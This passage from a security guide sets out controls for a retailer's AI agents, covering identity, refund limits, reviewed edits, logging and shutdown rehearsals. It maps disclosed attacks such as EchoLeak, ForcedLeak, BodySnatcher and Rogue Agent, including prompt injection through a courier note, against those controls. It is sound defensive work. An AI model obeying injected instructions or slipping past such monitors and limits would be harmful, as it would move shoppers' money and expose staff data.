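| Enforce refund rules in the refund function | Agent team | Request too much money, a stranger's order and an item the shopper did not choose | Automated test results |
| Keep outside text away from payments | Agent team | Put a harmless instruction in a test courier note | The conversation and the tool calls that followed |
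| Treat replies as untrusted | Agent team | Have a test agent reply with a link and an image | A copy of what the browser displayed |
| Block unlisted destinations | Platform team | Try an unlisted address from each function | The exceptions, with owners and expiry dates |
| Limit calls, running time and spending | Agent team | Make a test agent repeat a lookup until the limit stops it | The limits and the resulting alert |

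Aurelius and Vitruvius suggest the last item because an agent stuck in a loop can make thousands of calls within minutes. They recommend investigating any agent that uses three times its expected number of tokens.

#### Releasing

| Control | Owner | How to verify it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict production editing to the pipeline and two administrators | Platform team | Try to save a change as a developer | A monthly list of who can edit |
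| Require a second person for every edit, import and restore | Agent team | Try to merge your own change | The merge request and the approver's name |
| Test each change many times | Agent team | Put a known fault in a test copy and see whether the tests find it | The results of every run |
| Send shoppers only to an approved version | Agent team | Change the draft in the test project and confirm that the chat window does not show it | The environment named in the web server's settings |

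#### Running

| Control | Owner | How to verify it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have staff approve large refunds | Agent team, with limits set by the finance manager | Let a test request expire and confirm that no money moves | Who decided, when and why |
| Log edits, tool calls and refusals | Platform team | Make a test edit and a test refund, then find both | Edit records for 18 months |
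| Compare the live agent with the approved files every night | Platform team | Change one word in the test copy | The nightly results |
| Send alerts to a named person | Platform team | Trigger each alert once a month | Response times |
| Remove agents, tools and rights that nobody uses | Platform team | Compare the approved agents with those running | A dated review every quarter |

For the last item, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a registry of approved agents. The system should refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it.

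#### Responding

| Control | Owner | How to verify it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise someone on duty to stop the agent | Agent team | Phone that person unannounced and time a shutdown in the test project | Rehearsal dates and times |
| Revoke every credential the agent can use | Platform team | Try each old credential after a rehearsal | A list of credentials and where each one works |
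| Rebuild from reviewed files in a new project | Platform team | Rebuild the test copy without a backup | The script and the time it took |
| Find and inform the people affected | Agent team | List everyone who used the test agent in a chosen 15 minutes | Draft notices and the regulator's contact details |

### A shorter list for the FAQ bot

The FAQ bot holds no private data, and its only tool searches product pages. Eight items are enough for it:

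- its own project, separate from agents that handle money or personal data
- an account that can only search product pages
- few editors, and a second person to review every change
- a fixed version for the public
- a web server that removes outside links and images and blocks any reply asking for a password or card number
- limits on calls and spending
- a log of edits
- someone who can switch the bot off.

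The list omits logins, refund rules and staff approval because the bot can't do anything that needs them. It keeps the controls on editing because an edit could give the bot those abilities. The full list applies as soon as someone adds a tool that acts on another system or connects a source of personal data. Whoever reviews changes should watch for both.

Aurelius and Vitruvius set a slightly lower threshold. They consider lighter controls sufficient for AI with no tools, autonomous actions or multi-step work, and add further controls once an agent can access even one file or interface. Product search puts the FAQ bot just over that threshold, which is why its list includes a separate account for the bot.

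### The first five items

A retailer starting from the shared project and default identity can't do all 25 items at once. It should begin with these five:

1. **Turn on the logs.** The retailer can add most controls late, but it can't recover events that nobody logged. Changing the settings probably takes an administrator less than a day.
2. **Take the user's identity from a verified login.** Someone who exploits a missing check here needs only a browser, so the number of possible attackers is much larger than the 15 editors.
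3. **Put the refund rules in the refund function.** They apply whether the bad request comes from a courier's note, a dishonest shopper or an altered agent.
4. **Give each agent its own account.** Once the refund function accepts only the refund assistant's account, the number of people who could cause a refund through configuration falls from 15 to 5.
5. **Restrict production editing.** This reduces the 5 to the two administrators, plus the pipeline.

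Separate projects come sixth because moving an agent takes more work and separate accounts already provide much of the benefit. As part of the fourth item, a company on AgentCore should also deny the permission to run commands in live sessions, since anyone who holds it can bypass limits on edit rights.

Input screening isn't among the five, because attackers who adapt get past it too often.

### The disclosed cases against the controls

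The table assumes the customer had set up each control correctly before the attack. "Limited" means the attacker could still have done some harm, but to fewer people or systems.

| Case | Would have prevented it | Would have limited it | Would have made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue Agent | Isolation between agents, which only Google could add | One project per agent; fewer editors; no code blocks on sensitive agents | Service perimeter; dedicated accounts; input screening |
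| Dialogflow webhook and tool identity flaws | Permission checks that only Google could add | One project per agent; a refund function that accepts only its own caller | Dedicated accounts alone; input screening |
| Dialogflow playbook import flaw | A permission check that only Google could add | One project per agent; fewer people with Dialogflow roles | Dedicated accounts in the same project; input screening |
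| Agent Engine's default identity | Nothing, if the attacker may update the agent | A dedicated account; fewer editors | Input screening |
| AgentCore starter toolkit roles | A narrow role for each agent | One AWS account per agent | MicroVM isolation |
| AgentCore command permission | Denying the permission | Narrow roles; one AWS account per agent | Guardrails; microVM isolation |
| AgentCore Sandbox lookups | A private network with a lookup filter | An interpreter without a role | A firewall on connections alone |
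| BodySnatcher | Strong authentication when linking accounts | Removing the example agent, or narrowing what it could change | Confirmation by the user in the chat |
| ServiceNow agents recruiting one another | Separate teams of agents | Staff supervision of powerful tools | Delegated access; prompt injection protection |
| EchoLeak | Blocking all outside images, which only Microsoft could do | Less confidential material within the assistant's reach | The list of allowed domains |
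| ForcedLeak | Regular checks of allowed domains, which only Salesforce could make | Less customer data within the agent's reach | The list of allowed domains |
| Salesloft Drift | Better protection of tokens at Salesloft | Tokens with narrow rights; volume alerts; fast revocation | Review of the agent's configuration; input screening |

Only the vendor could have prevented the attack in six of the 12 rows, and the customer could have prevented it in five. In the remaining row, Agent Engine, an account with narrow permissions only reduces what an attacker can steal. A reader could fairly call that prevention for the storage buckets, since a support agent may not need to open them.

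#### The doubtful entries

The Rogue Agent row has the most doubtful entries. Giving each agent its own project would have protected the HR assistant only if Google shared the code environment no more widely than Varonis reports, which the retailer could not check. Avoiding code blocks on the HR assistant would have protected it even in a shared project, but a customer had no obvious reason to avoid a documented feature.

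The perimeter is marked "no difference" because Google ran the code outside it. A test of outbound access would have helped only if the customer then kept code blocks away from sensitive data or persuaded Google to fix them.

The benefit of "Fewer editors" is also uncertain. It removes the risk from a stolen agency account but not from a stolen administrator's session. Its entry for the import flaw is partly a guess because Google hasn't published the roles involved.

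In the row for the two Dialogflow identity flaws, a dedicated account would have changed little on its own because the editor could still have chosen the service agent. A refund function that rejected the service agent would have stopped the unwanted refunds, but it would not have protected Google's own services, which accepted the access token in the webhook case.

Two other entries benefit from hindsight. A lookup filter would have closed the AgentCore leak, but a customer who trusted AWS's original description of Sandbox mode would not have paid for a private network instead. The BodySnatcher entry relies on AppOmni's opinion.

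Even when a fault is in the provider's machines, the customer can decide how much to entrust to them. The retailer can leave optional features off, keep salary data out of a project that many people can edit, and enforce payment limits on its own systems.

### How published guidance compares

#### The joint guidance from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US National Security Agency, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026). The paper supports most of the checklist. It recommends a distinct identity for each agent, minimal rights, human approval for high-impact actions, logs that agents can't write to, and a tested response plan.

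The agencies are much more cautious about what agents should do, and tell organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the HR assistant and arguably the refund assistant. The checklist assumes the retailer has already decided to run both. A retailer that is still deciding could follow the agencies' advice to extend an agent's powers in phases. For example, it could start with order lookups, add refunds up to £50, and raise the limit if no problems appear in the logs.

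For configuration changes, the agencies recommend version control and rollback, integrity checks on task definitions, and regular audits of identity and privilege changes. They also want companies to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They don't recommend that a second person review a human editor's changes, and they don't discuss what else an edit to one agent can affect.

The paper presents rollback as a way to return to known good behaviour, but rollback would not have removed the program planted in Rogue Agent. The paper also recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. That might have exposed the replaced program, though only Google could have added the check.

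#### OWASP

OWASP, a community that publishes lists of common software risks, released one for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes ten risks and illustrates most of them with a real incident. The first risk is that an attacker changes an agent's goal, and the example is EchoLeak. The list also covers tool misuse, poisoned memory, and people who approve harmful actions because the agent explains them convincingly.

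None of the ten headings covers someone with edit permission changing an agent. The closest is "Identity & Privilege Abuse", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. That describes the shared service agent well, but not an attacker who deliberately uses the agency's stolen password.

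An architect should cite OWASP's risks by name, because the numbers can differ between sources. Aurelius and Vitruvius connect their design to OWASP's list but use ASI-10 for misplaced trust between agents and refer to an ASI-11. The published list ends at ASI10, "Rogue Agents", which covers agents that act against their purpose on their own. Varonis used the similar name Rogue Agent for something different, a flaw that let a person replace an agent's code.

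#### NIST

NIST, the US standards agency, now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. Its new documents can therefore still apply to an ordinary chatbot.

NIST's work on identity is the closest to the checklist. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a NIST post by Booth (2026), set out ten principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, keep its access temporary and revocable, and separate what it may do from what it decides to try. NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. The refund design uses all four. NIST also concedes that current standards and technology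 don't fully meet every principle, and it plans a practice guide.

NIST is more sceptical of human approval than the joint guidance. @IT's Japanese article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises an August post by Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*. Fisher warns that people who get frequent requests may approve them by reflex, as they do with repeated login prompts. Fisher describes an alternative called a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it goes outside that range. The coded refund limits work similarly.

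A third document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), is easier to misapply. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though its practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. The definition would therefore exclude a refund assistant obeying an instruction injected through a courier's note, so the retailer shouldn't use it to decide when to start a response.

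Several of the practices are still useful to the retailer, including single-use infrastructure and strict lists of network destinations. The agencies also want organisations to verify containment before an agent resumes work. Drift's customers needed that advice when Salesloft asked them to reconnect.

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the planned uses.

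#### The cloud providers

AWS and Google Cloud give the most exact instructions because they can name the setting to change. They also say more than the six agencies about configuration changes, including how to review edits and lock versions.

The providers' guides are weaker on what someone with an edit permission can reach. AWS includes the command permission in a broad ready-made policy, and Google Cloud's description of its perimeter was wrong about code blocks. A provider can't warn customers about a fault it hasn't found, and it may consider the behaviour that concerns a customer to be intended. Provider guides are therefore good sources for the building and releasing items, but the retailer has to test the platform items itself.

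#### Citing a recognised standard for configuration changes

An auditor may want the retailer to tie its checklist to a recognised standard. For configuration changes, the general catalogue is more useful than the agent-specific lists. Aurelius and Vitruvius apply its change control requirement, CM-03, to an agent's prompts, tool settings, safeguards and choice of model. They want approval each time a change moves from development to testing or from testing to production, and they use CM-04, on impact analysis, to assess what else the change might affect.

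The retailer can cite CM-03 for its second reviewer and CM-04 for the containment test. Aurelius and Vitruvius also call for running agents in short-lived containers with read-only system files. On Dialogflow CX, only Google can do this for code blocks, so the retailer's evidence for this requirement will be its own test results and Google's written answer.
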